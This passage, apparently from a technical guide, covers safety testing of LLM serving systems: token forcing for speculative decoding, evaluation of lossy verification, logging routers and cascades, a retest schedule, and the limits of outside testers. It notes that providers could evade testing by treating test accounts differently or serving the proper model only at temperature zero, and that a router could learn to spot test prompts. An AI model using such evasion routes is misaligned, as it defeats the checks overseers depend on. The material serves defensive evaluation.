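A mathematical proof already covers the exact verification method, so testers should look for errors in the software. They can check that the acceptance code reproduces a known distribution, then run token forcing on the complete server, with the batch sizes and answer lengths that users will get. If the service samples, they should also replay some answers through the target and check that every token was possible under the requested settings. A single token far outside the top-p or top-k limit is strong evidence of a fault, even without a statistical test.

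Swapping in a badly aligned drafter makes it easier to detect whether the drafter's behavior leaks into the system's answers. In the Llama pair from *Speculative Decoding at Temperature Zero*, the target refused 79% of harmful requests, the ordinary drafter 93% and the deliberately harmful one 2%. If a fault on 5% of these requests let the drafter alone decide whether to refuse, the ordinary drafter would raise the system's refusal rate by 0.7 percentage points, while the harmful one would lower it by 3.9. Detecting the larger change takes about 30 times fewer answers, because the number needed falls with the square of the change.

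Lossy verification has no such proof, so the service needs a new safety evaluation with its own drafter, acceptance rule and temperature. Testers should include jailbreaks and harmless requests, and take several samples per prompt. They should also try nearby temperatures, because a token can suddenly enter the allowed set as the temperature rises. If the rule applies only to hidden reasoning, the test must let the model finish reasoning before it answers. Systems that deliberately use a small model to steer a large one need the same kind of evaluation.

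For a router or a cascade, testers should send harmful prompts through the complete service and log which model wrote each answer, because the overall failure rate doesn't show how much it depends on routing. For example, a service might answer 12 of 400 harmful requests harmfully, a rate of 3%, with the strong model failing on two of 350 requests and the small model failing on ten of 50. If the router later sent half of all harmful requests to the small model, and each model kept its failure rate, the system's rate would rise to about 10%. In a cascade, testers should also log the answers that the deferral rule rejected and the scores it gave them.

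The prompts should include kinds of attack that were not in the router's training data, and whole conversations if the service can change models between turns. If the service has a fallback model, the test needs enough flagged requests to measure how that model handles them.

### When to test again

A test result applies only until someone changes the software or settings that it covers. How much to repeat depends on which part changed.

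| Change | Test to repeat |
|---|---|
| Drafter, with exact verification | Token forcing, especially if the new drafter uses different verification code |
| Drafter, with lossy verification | Safety evaluation of the complete system |
| Acceptance rule or its thresholds | Implementation checks if the new rule is exact, otherwise a safety evaluation |
| Kernel, GPU type, batch setting or serving software | Token forcing and a paired test of refusals |
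| Compression of any model | Safety evaluation of the compressed model |
| Temperature, other sampling settings or system prompt | Safety evaluation at the new settings |
| Router, deferral threshold or models in the pool | Harmful prompts through the complete service, with the chosen model logged |
| Fallback model or the classifier that triggers it | Flagged requests through the complete service, and an evaluation of any new fallback model |

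A router that keeps learning from live use, as OpenAI's router for GPT-5 did, can change without a clear date, so its operator needs to test on a schedule. Sending the same 300 harmful prompts every week and recording the share that each model answers would reveal gradual drift. The operator should keep this traffic out of the router's training data, or the router could learn to treat the test prompts differently from similar requests. If smaller models take over once an account reaches a usage limit, the operator should also run some of the tests from an account that has reached it.

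Customers may not know that a service has changed. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes how an ordinary user can compare a service's current answers with its earlier ones. The changes it considers include fine-tuning, compression, distillation and a new system prompt. Such a test can lead to a new safety evaluation, but it can't show whether the service has become less safe.

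### What an outside tester cannot check

An outside tester can measure how often a service answers a chosen set of prompts harmfully, but finding out why is much harder. Miao and colleagues note that a text-only test can't show whether a difference comes from another model, an added tool or some other change in the serving software. It also can't reliably distinguish a lossy acceptance rule from a fault in an exact one.

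Testers don't have a closed model's weights, so they can't use token forcing or the surprisal test. A two-sample test needs a trusted copy, but the only official source of a closed model is usually the developer's own service. If that service includes a router, comparing a reseller's service with it would show only whether the two services match, not whether either matches the model in the safety report.

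Testers also can't see how a system routes real traffic. *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways* (2026) observes that gateways, which pass customers' requests to several providers, typically don't disclose how they route them. A tester can sometimes estimate the share of test prompts that reach another model, but not the share of other users' harmful requests that do. A provider could also treat test accounts differently. *DiFR* points out that a dishonest provider could serve the right model only at temperature zero, where checking is easiest, and a cheaper one at every other temperature.

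Providers could make many of these checks possible by returning, with each answer, the name and version of the model that wrote it, the sampling settings, and any fallback. They would also need to disclose whether they use speculative decoding, which acceptance rule they apply, and when the rule or the drafter changes. Testers would still have to trust these records or check them by replaying a sample of answers through the model's weights. They can do this themselves if the weights are published, but a closed model requires someone with access to the provider's servers.
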